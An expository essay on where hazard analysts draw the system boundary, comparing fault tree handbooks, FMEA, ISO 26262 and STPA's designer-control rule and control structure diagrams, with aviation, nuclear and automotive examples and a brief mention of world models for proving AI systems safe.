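# Drawing the system boundary in hazard analysis, from STPA to AI world models

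## What a system boundary is in hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that studies how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone has built it or switched it on. Analysts call the harm a loss, which can be a death, a wrecked vehicle, a leak of sensitive information, a failed mission, or anything else the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who wrote the handbook for a method called STPA, define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A chemical plant that has released toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from everyone.

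The system boundary is the line between what an analyst examines as the system and its surroundings. Everything outside the line that can affect the system, or that the system can affect, is its environment. For example, the wind is part of a plant's environment. The definition of a hazard makes sense only once somebody has decided where the boundary lies. Engineers have drawn such boundaries around reactors, aircraft and cars for decades. Researchers who hope to prove an AI system safe now face a similar choice. Their proof would rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, and they have to decide how much of the world to include in it.

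*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which grew out of a course for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, describes placing the external boundaries as perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system. According to the handbook, engineers observe reality, build a model of it, analyse the model, and base their decision on the results. Because they analyse the model rather than reality itself, a gross error in the model leads to a gross error in the decision.

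### The system and its environment

The Fault Tree Handbook defines a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". The word "deterministic" is misleading, since here it means only that the system can be identified. The plumbing in a house meets this requirement, while Dante's Inferno does not. The handbook adds that a system must do something, and admits that the definition is of little practical use until the analyst specifies which aspect of the system's performance is of concern. An analyst may need three different definitions of the same system to study whether it does its job, whether it fails dangerously and whether it runs over budget.

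Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together as a whole to achieve a common goal. They drop the requirement that the components interact directly, because some are related only through the goal. A shoe, a star and a locomotive are not a system, but they could be if someone thought of a reason to consider them together.

Both definitions are recursive. A submarine is one element of a flotilla and is itself a system with a hull, a propulsion system and a navigation system, each of which an analyst can divide again. The physical object doesn't determine the level at which to analyze it, so Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction, a model that the viewer makes of the physical world. In their example, an airline sees an airport as a place to load and unload passengers and cargo, so its model includes check-in counters, ramps and taxiways. The owner of a shop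 in the terminal sees the airport as a source of customers, so the components that matter are the shops and the people in them. The two would draw different system boundaries for the same airport, and both would be valid.

A system boundary doesn't have to follow a physical edge. Vesely and colleagues compare it to the boundary used in thermodynamics, a real or imaginary surface drawn around a quantity of gas to account for the mass and energy that cross it. In hazard analysis, the boundary similarly determines which effects count as inputs (what the environment does to the system) and which count as outputs (what the system does to the environment). An analyst can therefore leave something outside the boundary and still consider its effects, for example by treating the power grid as part of the environment and asking what happens to the system when the supply fails.

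An analysis can miss hazards that involve things left both outside the system and off the list of inputs. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company on the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on the region's ferries were moving with their engines off, so the device disabled them. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas use the incident to show that a system can fail when none of its components has failed. It also shows why the choice of boundary matters. An analyst who considered only the car, its driver and a possible thief would have found that the device worked as designed. To see the problem, the analyst would have had to include the ferry in the system or at least among its inputs.

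### How wide, how fine and for how long

An analyst sets the extent of a hazard analysis by deciding where to draw the system boundary, how small the smallest parts should be, and what period to cover.

Vesely and colleagues illustrate the outer boundary with a desk telephone, which in 1981 meant an earpiece, a cord and a cradle. The system could be the telephone alone, or it could include the line to the wall jack, the jack, the wires to the telephone pole and the junction box on the pole. It could even extend to the lines and switching equipment of the district, the nation and the world. The choice depends on the problem being analyzed. If the bell is too quiet to be noticed in a remote part of the house, the causes are in the telephone or in the rooms between it and the listener, so the boundary can be close in. Static on the line could enter at any point along the wire, so analyzing it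 requires a boundary much further out.

The example is a good one, but it is easier than most real cases because it begins with a complaint, which gives the analyst a clue to where the cause lies. An analyst with a new design has only an outcome to prevent, and must judge how far away its causes could be before finding any of them. Vesely and colleagues write that the aspect of performance under study "partially" settles the boundary. It helps the analyst decide which way to move the boundary, but helps less in deciding where to stop.

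The limit of resolution is an internal boundary that sets how finely the analysis divides the system. The analyst of the telephone could treat it as a single part, or divide it into components as small as the transmitter and screws, and could in principle continue to molecules, atoms and nuclei. Once the limit is set, the analysis covers interactions among parts of that size and assumes no knowledge of what happens inside them. The purpose of the work gives firmer guidance here. An analyst can study the reliability of a whole population of television sets well without any microscopic physics, and one calculating a probability of failure should stop at components for which failure data exist.

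According to Vesely and colleagues, the outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is, and the limit of resolution determines how detailed it is. A study of the whole national telephone network is comprehensive, but if it treats each exchange as a single part, it will miss causes inside an exchange. A study of one handset down to the last screw is detailed but too narrow to explain static that comes from the telephone pole. More detail does not make up for a boundary in the wrong place, though a long report full of component data may give that impression.

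The time period is the boundary choice that analysts can most easily leave unstated. The handbook gives the example of a man who trades in his car for a new one every two years. The maintenance policy that makes sense for him over two years is quite different from the one that would make sense if he meant to run the car for as long as it lasts. The car and the level of detail are the same in both analyses, but slow processes such as corrosion, which hardly matter over two years, matter a great deal over the car's full life.

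The physical boundary can shift as a system moves from one operating phase to another or as engineers modify the design, and Vesely and colleagues want analysts to review it after each such change. They even treat a failure as producing a new system. A four-engine aircraft that has lost one engine has different landing characteristics from the intact aircraft, and one that has lost two could be any of six different systems, depending on which two. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's update of the older text, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) make time an explicit part of the scope. The analyst records which version of the design the analysis covers, what historical period it applies to and what state the components are in at the start. The analysis therefore covers one configuration and does not automatically hold for the next.

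### When the right boundary is out of reach

A larger system takes more money, time and staff to analyse. If these run short and no more efficient method is available, the analyst has to draw a smaller boundary, even if they know it should be larger. For example, a person with poor television reception could arguably include the state of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, in the analysis because it affects the signal. But analysing the ionosphere is impractical for a householder, so Vesely and colleagues, who give this example, advise narrowing the goal to finding which way to point the roof antenna, which requires analysing only a smaller system.

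Narrowing the boundary saves effort, but it also narrows the question that the analysis can answer. A householder who left out the ionosphere and still promised good reception would be claiming more than the analysis could support. The same is true of safety, where the temptation to overclaim is stronger because people would rather hear "this system is safe" than "this system is safe against the causes that we had time to consider". A calculated probability of failure has the same weakness, since it covers only the events that the analyst included.

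### Fixing the boundary and reporting it

Vesely and colleagues write that analysts should ideally set the system boundaries and the limit of resolution before the analysis begins and then keep to them. In practice, analysts may learn something that forces a change. For example, the schematics may turn out to be less detailed than expected. Such a change is legitimate as long as it is visible, so the final report should devote a main section to the boundaries, the limit of resolution and any changes to either.

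Stamatelatos and colleagues keep the rule and have analysts define the scope and the resolution in separate steps before drawing the first branch of a fault tree. They acknowledge that analysts often revise the resolution during construction, and they require them to document any change to the boundaries.

Fixing a system boundary in advance is one way to decide what information is relevant to an analysis. The case for doing so is mostly anecdotal, though the anecdotes are plausible. Vesely and colleagues warn against collecting information before deciding what is relevant, using the invented example of Professor Jones, who is very senior and well funded. He starts gathering data in his own specialty, follows one fascinating question to another, and is still far from anything useful when the decision is due.

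In their other anecdote, a true one, one of them had worked in his youth as a draftsman on minesweepers. His office had separate sections for the hull, the wiring and the plumbing, each content to work within its own area. When someone tried to combine the drawings for the gyro room, pipes and wires ran into ventilation ducts, and a drain from the toilet on the deck above kept the door from opening properly. Every section had presumably done sound work inside its own boundary. Large hazard analyses are divided in the same way, with each contractor responsible for a subsystem, and nobody is responsible for a fault that lies between two subsystems unless both contractors have written down where their part ends.

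### Four practices, and where each begins

In a deductive hazard analysis, the analyst assumes that the system has failed in a particular way and works back to the causes. In an inductive analysis, the analyst assumes a fault in one part and works forward to its consequences. Stamatelatos and colleagues hold that identifying a complete set of accident sequences generally requires both.

Fault tree analysis is deductive. It starts from a single undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards step by step to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Boeing, which applied the technique to the Minuteman missile, credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving it in 1962.

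Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists a system's parts and the ways each can fail, then traces each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. For example, if two amplifiers are wired in parallel, the system keeps working when one fails open but fails when one short-circuits.

The direction of the analysis affects when the boundary matters. Someone who works backwards from a dry faucet can pass valve after valve until they reach the water company, and needs the outer boundary to know when to stop. In an FMEA, the limit of resolution comes first because it determines which parts are listed. The outer boundary matters later, when the analyst has to decide how far to follow the effects of their failures.

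ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and prescribes a process more than a technique. In the concept phase described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers define the "item" under analysis, identify the hazardous events that its malfunctions could cause, and derive safety goals and then requirements from those events. They can use other methods within this process. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2018) applied both STPA and a form of FMEA when it followed the process for a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane.

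STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the losses that stakeholders want to prevent and the system-level hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. From each hazard, the analyst works back to the commands that could cause it and the circumstances in which a controller might issue them. Because STPA treats safety as a control problem, the analyst should draw the system boundary to include the parts that the system's designers have some control over.

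## In STPA, the boundary follows what the designer can control

In STPA's first step, the analyst sets the system boundary after the stakeholders name their losses and before anyone lists the hazards. A hazard must be a condition of the system inside that boundary, but a loss can happen anywhere.

### Losses can happen outside the system

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders (users, producers, customers, operators), asking what each values, and restating each value as a loss. For example, if a stakeholder values transportation, the loss is "loss of transportation". Losses shouldn't name components or causes, so "brake failure" shouldn't be listed, and the analyst should record any loss that the study deliberately leaves out. In the car example in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the losses include damage to objects outside the vehicle and loss of customer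 satisfaction.

Some losses depend on events that designers can't control. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) lists the losses for a spacecraft meant to explore an icy moon of an outer planet. In one of them, a future mission finds microbes from Earth on the moon and mistakes them for native life. This could happen years after the spacecraft has stopped working, and it depends on what later scientists conclude. The designers can still control whether their hardware carries microbes, so the corresponding hazard is that the hardware contaminates the moon.

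### The designer-control rule

The handbook's rule is to include the parts of the system over which its designers have some control. Leveson argues for this more fully. An analyst could draw the boundary anywhere, so the choice has to depend on what is useful. If we expect designers to eliminate or control hazards, those hazards must lie within what they can design. Leveson applies the rule to *conditions related to the accident* rather than *parts of the system*. Her version is easier to apply, because an analyst who can already list the system's parts has settled most of the boundary.

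Ladkin, who examined Leveson's definitions using formal logic, calls this criterion the "boundary assumption" and illustrates it with an airport. The condition of the runway belongs to the system because staff can clear snow and debris and divert aircraft in the meantime, whereas the weather belongs to the environment because they can only wait out a storm.

Leveson and Thomas apply the rule to a nuclear power plant. People could die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby city. Engineers can't control the wind and may not be able to control where the city is, so both belong to the environment. They can control the release through the plant's design, so the hazard is "nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials". The handbook links this hazard to loss of life, loss of mission, environmental loss and loss of power generation. The hazard includes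 neither the wind nor the city, so it would be the same for a plant in an empty desert.

The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the plant must not release dangerous materials. Other constraints cover what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding.

### Three criteria for a hazard

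This use of the word "hazard" differs from the everyday one. As Ladkin points out, if a football bounces into the road with a child running after it, a driver would call that a hazard. Likewise, people in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard. In STPA, the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain. This can count as a hazard because Leveson allows a hazard to be a relationship between the system and something outside it.

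Leveson and Thomas give three criteria that every hazard has to meet. All the formulations below are theirs except the one about office walls.

| Criterion | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| It is a state of the system as a whole, and neither a component-level cause nor a state of the environment | Hydraulic leak | Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground |
| It leads to a loss in some worst-case environment | Plant's office walls are the wrong colour | Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials |
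| It is a state to prevent | Aircraft in flight | Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight |

The first criterion is there because naming a component in the hazard narrows the search for causes from the start. An analyst who writes "hydraulic leak" will look at the hydraulics and may overlook a pilot who brakes late or software that releases the brakes at the wrong moment. A good formulation leaves open whether the cause is a broken part, a design error, a flawed requirement or a human action. "Controlled flight of aircraft into terrain" qualifies even though everything on board may be working. ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly, starting from malfunctions.

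The worst-case criterion excludes very little, because almost anything a machine does could hurt somebody in unlucky enough circumstances. The handbook gives no example of a state that fails it, and a realistic one is hard to find. This is why the third criterion matters. Leveson observes that if a hazard were anything with the potential to do harm, every airborne plane would be in a hazardous state, and designers could do little about that except keep planes on the ground. She therefore limits hazards to states that the system should never be in.

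### The logic of the worst case

Leveson condenses the relationship into one line: "Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)". It helps to spell this out, in notation that is not hers. Let $s$ be a state of the system and $e$ a set of conditions in the environment, and let $\text{Loss}(s,e)$ mean that the two together lead to a loss. Then

$$s \text{ is hazardous} \iff \text{there is some } e \text{ such that } \text{Loss}(s,e).$$

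The words "there is some" make this a worst-case definition. A state is hazardous if it leads to a loss in even one environment, so the analyst doesn't need to know how likely that environment is. If $s$ is not hazardous, it doesn't lead to a loss in any environment. A system that avoids every hazardous state is therefore safe from the listed losses, regardless of environmental conditions such as wind.

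However, that guarantee covers every state that meets the definition. What the analyst actually has is a list that people wrote, from which the third criterion has removed states like "aircraft in flight". Avoiding everything on the list prevents losses only under a further condition:

$$\text{every route to a loss passes through at least one listed hazard.}$$

Removing "aircraft in flight" from the list of hazards is harmless if this condition holds. A flight can end in a collision, but only after the aircraft comes too close to something, which is a listed hazard. If even one route to a loss avoids every listed hazard, the designers can satisfy all their constraints and the loss can still occur.

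Leveson's arrow points one way, from the hazard and the environment to the accident. The personal blog Entropic Thoughts writes the same relationship with a double arrow, which adds that every accident involves a hazard. Applied to a written list of hazards, that addition assumes the analysts missed none.

Ladkin built a small system to show that an accident can happen without a hazard coming first. He used Leveson's 1995 wording, in which a hazard together with conditions in the environment leads "inevitably" to an accident. His example amounts to three counters, x, y and z, which each read 1, 2 or 3 and can only go up. Counters x and y are the system, and z is the environment. One counter moves at a time, by one step, and every available step is equally likely. Both x and y start at 1, while z is equally likely to start at any of its three values. The goal is to get y to 3 while x stays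 at 1. The accident occurs if x is at 1, y is at 2 and z is at 3.

The system is in a hazardous state when x is at 1 and y is at 2, because z then only has to reach 3. The starting state isn't hazardous under the 1995 definition, even if z is already at 3, because x might move first, after which the loss can no longer happen. But if y moves first, the system goes straight from a non-hazardous state into the loss. Ladkin calculates the overall probability of loss as 49/162, or about 30%. Roughly four-fifths of that comes from runs that were never in a hazardous state before the loss.

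Ladkin concludes that defining risk through hazards alone is seriously misleading, which seems right for calculating risk. The example is a weaker objection to using hazards for prevention. The loss requires x at 1 and y at 2, so a system that never entered that combination would never suffer the loss. But the hazard and the loss occur in the same step, which leaves no time to detect the hazard and prevent the loss.

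Another difficulty is that the system can't reach its goal without y passing through 2, so forbidding the combination would be like forbidding flight. A usable hazard would have to be defined in terms of z, as "too close to the mountain" is defined in terms of the mountain, and the designers would then need a way to know where z is.

Loosening the definition doesn't solve the problem. Ladkin considers counting a state as hazardous if it raises the likelihood of an accident above some threshold. The chance of going directly from the starting state to the loss is 13/54. If the threshold is lower, every state from which an accident is possible becomes a hazard. If it is higher, most of the losses still have no hazard before them. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a hazardous state as one "for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur". Taken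 literally, this would include Ladkin's starting state, but also an aircraft in flight. It is probably a summary for readers new to the method rather than a new definition, and we would still need the criterion that hazards are states to prevent.

### How much prediction the rule saves

The rule is useful because designers don't have to forecast everything around their system. Leveson notes that dangerous plants are often built far from towns, which then grow towards them because people want to live near their jobs or because the land is cheap. An analysis that relied on the surrounding land being empty would then be out of date, even if the plant hadn't changed. Treating any release as a hazard avoids this problem, because it amounts to assuming from the start that people live nearby.

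This helps only with cases where the environment turns a hazard into a loss. The environment can also push a system into the hazard. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look for such disturbances when they search for causes. Their examples include lightning that affects an aircraft's electrical system, a bird in an engine and a runway so wet that the wheels lose their grip.

Assuming the worst is much less helpful here. No aircraft can withstand every storm, so designers have to make assumptions about the storms it will meet, and those assumptions can be wrong. Leveson writes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its operating environment. She recommends identifying the assumptions behind a design during the hazard analysis, so that people can watch for signs that they no longer hold. This is sensible, but it requires some of the prediction that assuming the worst seemed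 to make unnecessary.

### Whether the list is complete

Leveson writes that "no tools exist for identifying hazards" and that identifying them depends on expertise in the field and subjective judgement. She thinks this is usually not difficult, and that most mistakes come in later steps. In her view there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. Sometimes an authority fixes the set, as when the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including inadequate security. The handbook notes that the list stays open, since later steps of STPA may uncover new hazards.

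These replies explain who decides what goes on the list, but they don't show that the list covers every way a loss can happen. Stakeholders can agree and still all have overlooked the same thing.

Leveson's example of an automatic door shows how easily this could happen. For the door by itself, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. If the door is in a building, people also need to get out when there is a fire. If it is on a train, it must not open while the train is moving or when it isn't lined up with a platform, but the platform constraint conflicts with passengers' possible need to escape between stations. Studying only the door would not reveal the constraints that come from the building or the train. Leveson recommends starting from the hazards of the train and working down to the door. This is good advice, but it requires someone to analyse the train. A door manufacturer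 who controlled only the door and followed only the designer-control rule would not have done that analysis.

### Who counts as the designer

The boundary depends on who applies the rule. The designers of a chemical plant control whether it releases toxic gas, so they draw the boundary around the plant. The local or state government may control where people live, through zoning laws, and how well the community has prepared for an emergency. A government analyzing the same possible deaths would therefore include land use, evacuation and medical treatment within its boundary.

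Leveson accepts this consequence. She holds designers responsible only for what they can control, which includes any safety requirements that the designers of the larger system have passed down to them. She also says that somebody should analyse the larger system, including its social and organisational parts, because some hazards are easier to remove there. A hazard in a spacecraft launch might be awkward to remove by changing the spacecraft but easy to remove by changing the launch procedure, and a team that looks only at the spacecraft won't see that option.

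The explosion at the Texas City refinery suggests that a narrow view of the system can miss causes that someone else could control. One cause Leveson lists is that trailers stood too close to a process unit handling highly hazardous material. An engineer responsible only for the unit could reasonably have treated the position of nearby people as part of the environment, like the wind, but the refinery's management could have moved the trailers.

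Two designers can also each do their part and still leave a problem between their systems. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots received conflicting instructions from air traffic control on the ground and from TCAS, an onboard collision avoidance system. Leveson reports that the hazards considered during the design of TCAS included interference with a controller's safety-related advice. But neither the designers of TCAS nor those of the ground system could decide alone which instruction the pilots should follow. Leveson says such conflicts need a decision at a higher level, which then constrains both systems. This works if there is a higher level with the authority to decide. Otherwise, nobody is responsible for resolving the conflict.

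### Influence that falls short of control

The handbook isn't consistent about factors that designers can affect but not determine. It puts whatever they have "some control" over inside the boundary, but according to the next sentence, losses may involve aspects of the environment over which the designer or operator has "only partial control". Partial control is some control, so the same factor could go on either side of the boundary. For instance, a company can't move a city, but it may be able to choose a site further from it. Leveson's earlier book avoids the contradiction by describing the environment as involving things over which the designer or operator has no control. But anything the designers can affect would then be part of the system, which might make it very large.

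For the nuclear plant, a mistake here probably reduces safety very little, because the worst case still assumes that people live downwind even if the analyst leaves the city outside the boundary. But then nobody asks how the designers could have used their influence. Leveson says the designers of a chemical plant, for example, can't run the local emergency services but should provide the information needed to plan for a release.

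The distinction matters more when a system does harm by changing how the people around it behave. Leveson describes medical information systems that led to new kinds of losses, and says their developers often paid little attention to how the software would affect doctors' and nurses' work. The developers' design influenced that work, but they didn't control it. If they had treated the ward as part of the environment, they could have checked that the software displayed everything correctly and found nothing wrong. Leveson criticises engineers for drawing "convenient boundaries around the technical components", and wants the analysis to include the people who use a system from the beginning. To do that, an analyst has to read "some control" broadly enough to include influence over people who can still act differently.

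## What goes into STPA's control structure diagram

After listing the hazards, an STPA analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then asks when each command in the diagram could be dangerous. Leaving a command or a controller off the diagram therefore has much the same effect as drawing the system boundary too narrowly.

### The control loop

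The diagram consists of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the state of that process. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature by calling for hot or cool air and receives a measurement of that temperature as feedback.

A controller also needs a control algorithm, which is its procedure for choosing commands, and a process model, which is its internal beliefs about the process and its surroundings. In a machine, these beliefs are stored values. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a process model contains the current state of the system, the ways the process can change state, and the required relationships among the system's variables.

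The process model matters because a controller acts on it even when it is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. These sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Although no part had broken, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

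The diagram has five kinds of element: controllers, controlled processes, control actions, feedback, and other inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback. Analysts place each controller above whatever it controls, so control actions point down and feedback points up. Horizontal arrows can show information passing between controllers at the same level. A box can be both a controller and a controlled process. For example, an aircraft's automation commands the physical systems below it and takes commands from the flight crew above it.

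Height in the diagram represents authority, not the ability to cause a response. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control but can't give it orders, so the pilot is drawn below air traffic control. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. According to Leveson and Thomas, control means making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and usually involves supervising whatever is below.

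They add that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter much. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, the step that examines commands will skip it, but a later step that examines late or missing feedback should turn up the same problem. This doesn't help when an arrow is missing from the diagram altogether.

### Braking an aircraft

The handbook's main worked example begins with the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. To prevent this, something has to control how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers. Slowing down requires wheel brakes, reverse thrust or similar subsystems, so the analyst draws these below the flight crew.

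The analyst then has to decide who or what controls the wheel brakes. The crew could do it alone, but Leveson and Thomas add a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), which can brake automatically on landing or when the crew abandon a takeoff. They then assign responsibilities:

- The flight crew decide when and how to brake, set up the BSCU, and monitor it so that they can disable it and brake manually if it malfunctions.
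- The BSCU applies the brakes when the crew ask, brakes automatically when the crew have set it to, and pulses the brakes if the aircraft skids.
- The wheel brakes slow the wheels on command.

These responsibilities determine the control actions. For example, if the crew must take over from a faulty BSCU, they need one command to disable it and another to brake without it. The analyst adds both to the diagram.

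The analyst identifies the feedback by asking what information each controller needs. The BSCU can pulse the brakes during a skid only if its process model includes whether the aircraft is skidding. It can get this from wheel speeds and from an inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's motion. To brake automatically, it has to detect that the aircraft has landed or that the crew have abandoned the takeoff. Switches that detect weight on the wheels can indicate a landing, and the angle of the throttle lever can indicate an abandoned takeoff. The BSCU also has to report its faults to the crew so that they know when it is malfunctioning.

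This procedure gives a reason for every arrow and exposes any responsibility that a controller lacks the information to carry out. It doesn't guarantee that the information is right. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the wheel speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The BSCU registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. The diagram includes the correct feedback arrow, but the signal is misleading.

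### How refinement moves the limit of resolution

The analyst refines the diagram by drawing what is inside a box. Each refinement moves the limit of resolution to smaller parts and lets the analyst state constraints that the previous diagram could not express. Leveson and Thomas describe the aircraft at four levels of detail, and the table gives one constraint from each.

| What the diagram distinguishes | A constraint at this level |
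|---|---|
| Pilot, automation, physical aircraft | The pilot must command enough thrust to manoeuvre safely |
| Reverse thrusters, spoilers, wheel brakes | Spoilers must deploy when the wheel brakes activate above a set speed |
| Flight crew, BSCU, wheel brakes | The crew must not power off the BSCU during automatic braking |
| The BSCU's hydraulic controller and three valves | The controller must pulse the anti-skid valve in a skid |

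The spoiler constraint shows why it helps to start from the larger system. Spoilers are wing panels that help slow the aircraft, and a team that drew only the wheel brakes would have had no reason to mention them. The most detailed level reveals a different problem. The anti-skid function detects a skid partly from low wheel speed, but the wheels also turn slowly during a slow taxi, so the function might release the brakes then. To find this problem, an analyst has to know how the function detects a skid, which the diagram doesn't show when the BSCU is a single box.

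Analysts also group people and commands to keep the diagram readable. Two or three pilots become a "flight crew", and many separate movements of levers and switches become a "climb manoeuvre". A command to a remotely piloted aircraft may pass through a button, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but the first diagram needs only one arrow from the pilot to the aircraft. Grouping is sensible early on, but it leaves out detail. For example, a diagram with one box for the crew can't show two pilots giving conflicting commands.

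Labels can also hide detail. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to avoid vague labels such as "status" and to name the information, as in "wheel speed". But they also describe a signal called "flaps extended", which one aircraft system sends to others and which could have any of four meanings. For example, it could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position or that they have reached their first extended position, which can happen 5 to 10 seconds later. It could also refer to the position of the pilot's lever, which may not match the flaps' position if the hydraulics have failed. If engineers change which of these the signal reports, other systems may behave differently even though the arrow and its label stay the same. An analyst therefore needs to record how the system computes the signal as well as its name.

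### How far up the diagram goes

In a simple diagram for aviation, air traffic control is above the flight crew, who are above the automation and the physical aircraft. An airline also controls its crews by giving them standard operating procedures, so an analyst can place it above them. Regulators go above the airline. Leveson and Thomas's example diagram for a regulated industry shows the organisations that develop the system on one side and those that operate it on the other. In aviation and nuclear power, international bodies are above the national ones.

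An aircraft manufacturer doesn't control its regulator, so under the designer-control rule the regulator belongs to the environment, but it can still appear on the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that the first control structure can include the system's operating environment, and they use this wider diagram to identify the external requirements the design must meet. The top of the diagram is therefore not necessarily the system boundary, and the analyst should mark the boundary separately. Otherwise, a reader could assume that the study analysed the regulator's decisions when it only took them as given.

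According to the handbook, the scope depends on the goal of the engineering work, and several diagrams may be useful. The examples in its appendix vary widely in scope. One covers drug approval in the United States, and another covers a car's auto-hold function, which keeps the brakes on after the driver has stopped and released the pedal. A diagram of a procedure for aircraft flying along the same route includes two flight crews, two air traffic controllers and their manager. A proton therapy machine has two diagrams, one of the whole machine and one that shows the delivery of treatment in more detail, with the patient included for context. The appendix doesn't explain why each diagram stops where it does, so it is more useful for finding templates than for finding rules.

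Influences from outside a control loop appear in the diagram as additional arrows. In the diagram of the flight procedure, GPS satellites supply data to the aircraft without controlling them. Other arrows go directly into the controlled process and represent disturbances, such as weather, or ordinary inputs, such as passengers and cargo, whose weight affects how an aircraft handles. A later version of the handbook's general model also has a box for other controllers that affect the same process, such as maintenance staff.

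Leaving out that last box can hide a fatal hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door open while he was in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The interlock held it open for several hours, but the command stayed active. When the worker released the interlock, the door closed and killed him. A diagram showing only the cockpit and the door would have omitted the worker, who could delay the command and still be in the door's path when it took effect.

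### People and organisations as controllers

STPA represents people the same way it represents machines. An operator is a controller whose process model is a mental model and whose control algorithm consists of procedures, training and decision-making habits. A pilot needs a model of the aircraft, the surrounding airspace and the automation, and many pilot errors come from misunderstanding what the automation is doing.

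In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landing in Moscow touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, therefore stayed off. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment. In the diagram's terms, the pilots' command was reasonable given their mental model, but the model was wrong. An analyst would ask what feedback could have shown them that the reversers hadn't deployed.

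Missing feedback can also explain behaviour that looks careless. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, even though the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. Pilots feel a real aircraft's nose dip slightly when it stops. The simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so they pressed harder and for longer. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the simulator's software rather than blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

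An arrow from one person to another means only that the design provides a way to send a command, not that the second person will obey it. Air traffic control may fail to send an instruction, the instruction may be wrong, or the pilot may refuse it for a good reason. Analysts look for reasons why someone might act unsafely rather than trying to settle in advance how people will behave. For example, the crew may leave a faulty BSCU switched on because their procedures don't tell them to switch it off when the fault indication appears. The analysts would then look higher in the diagram, at whoever writes the procedures.

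Organisations can be controllers too. Leveson and Thomas give an example of a company's engineering structure with four controllers at the same level. Everyone assumes that these four will coordinate projects among themselves, but the diagram makes it easy to see that nobody is responsible for this. The only controller above them is the company president, who probably shouldn't be doing this job.

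Treating people as controllers brings them into the analysis from the start, but it can also lead analysts to treat them like automatic devices such as thermostats. The STPA Handbook acknowledges that an earlier general model, which used one box for both human and automated controllers, left out important differences, and its newer model separates them. This helps, but a box labelled "flight crew" still doesn't show fatigue or fear, so analysts have to remember to ask about them.

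### What the diagram leaves out

The control structure models functions, so its arrows don't have to correspond to wires or pipes. It is therefore good at showing missing feedback and conflicting commands, but Leveson and Thomas write that it does not typically capture purely physical or geometric relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how fire spreads.

This omission is serious for some hazards. If the cables for a main braking system and its backup run through the same compartment, a fire there could destroy both, but the control structure would show them as two independent paths to the brakes. The diagram would also leave out the drain that blocked the minesweeper's gyro-room door, because no commands pass between the drain and the door.

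Analysts return to some physical causes in STPA's last step, when they work out how each hazard could occur. They add sensors and actuators to the diagram and consider failures, power loss, wear and outside disturbances. An incident with an aircraft's lithium-ion battery shows the kind of link they can find. If the battery malfunctioned, the environmental control system was supposed to open valves and remove the smoke. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves couldn't move. An analyst who asked what the valves needed to work could have found the shared dependence on power.

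Links that consist only of proximity are harder to find, because no command or supply connects the parts. The passage about proximity and fire gives no particular method for finding them. To cover these links, an analyst needs a physical model alongside the control structure, such as a layout drawing that shows which parts share a compartment. The analyst can then treat fire as a disturbance that affects everything in that compartment at once. The resulting safeguard may also be physical. Leveson and Thomas count passive design features as a form of control, including an engine casing that stops broken fan blades from hitting anything else. The casing receives no commands and sends no feedback, so it is easy to leave off a diagram of control loops.

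### Whether STPA has a stopping rule

One objection is that the analyst has no way to know when to stop expanding the diagram, since every box has smaller parts and almost every controller answers to somebody. The usual reply is that the diagram doesn't have to be complete, because analysts refine it as they go. They can begin with a single controller, control action and controlled process, and they will find some of what is missing during the analysis.

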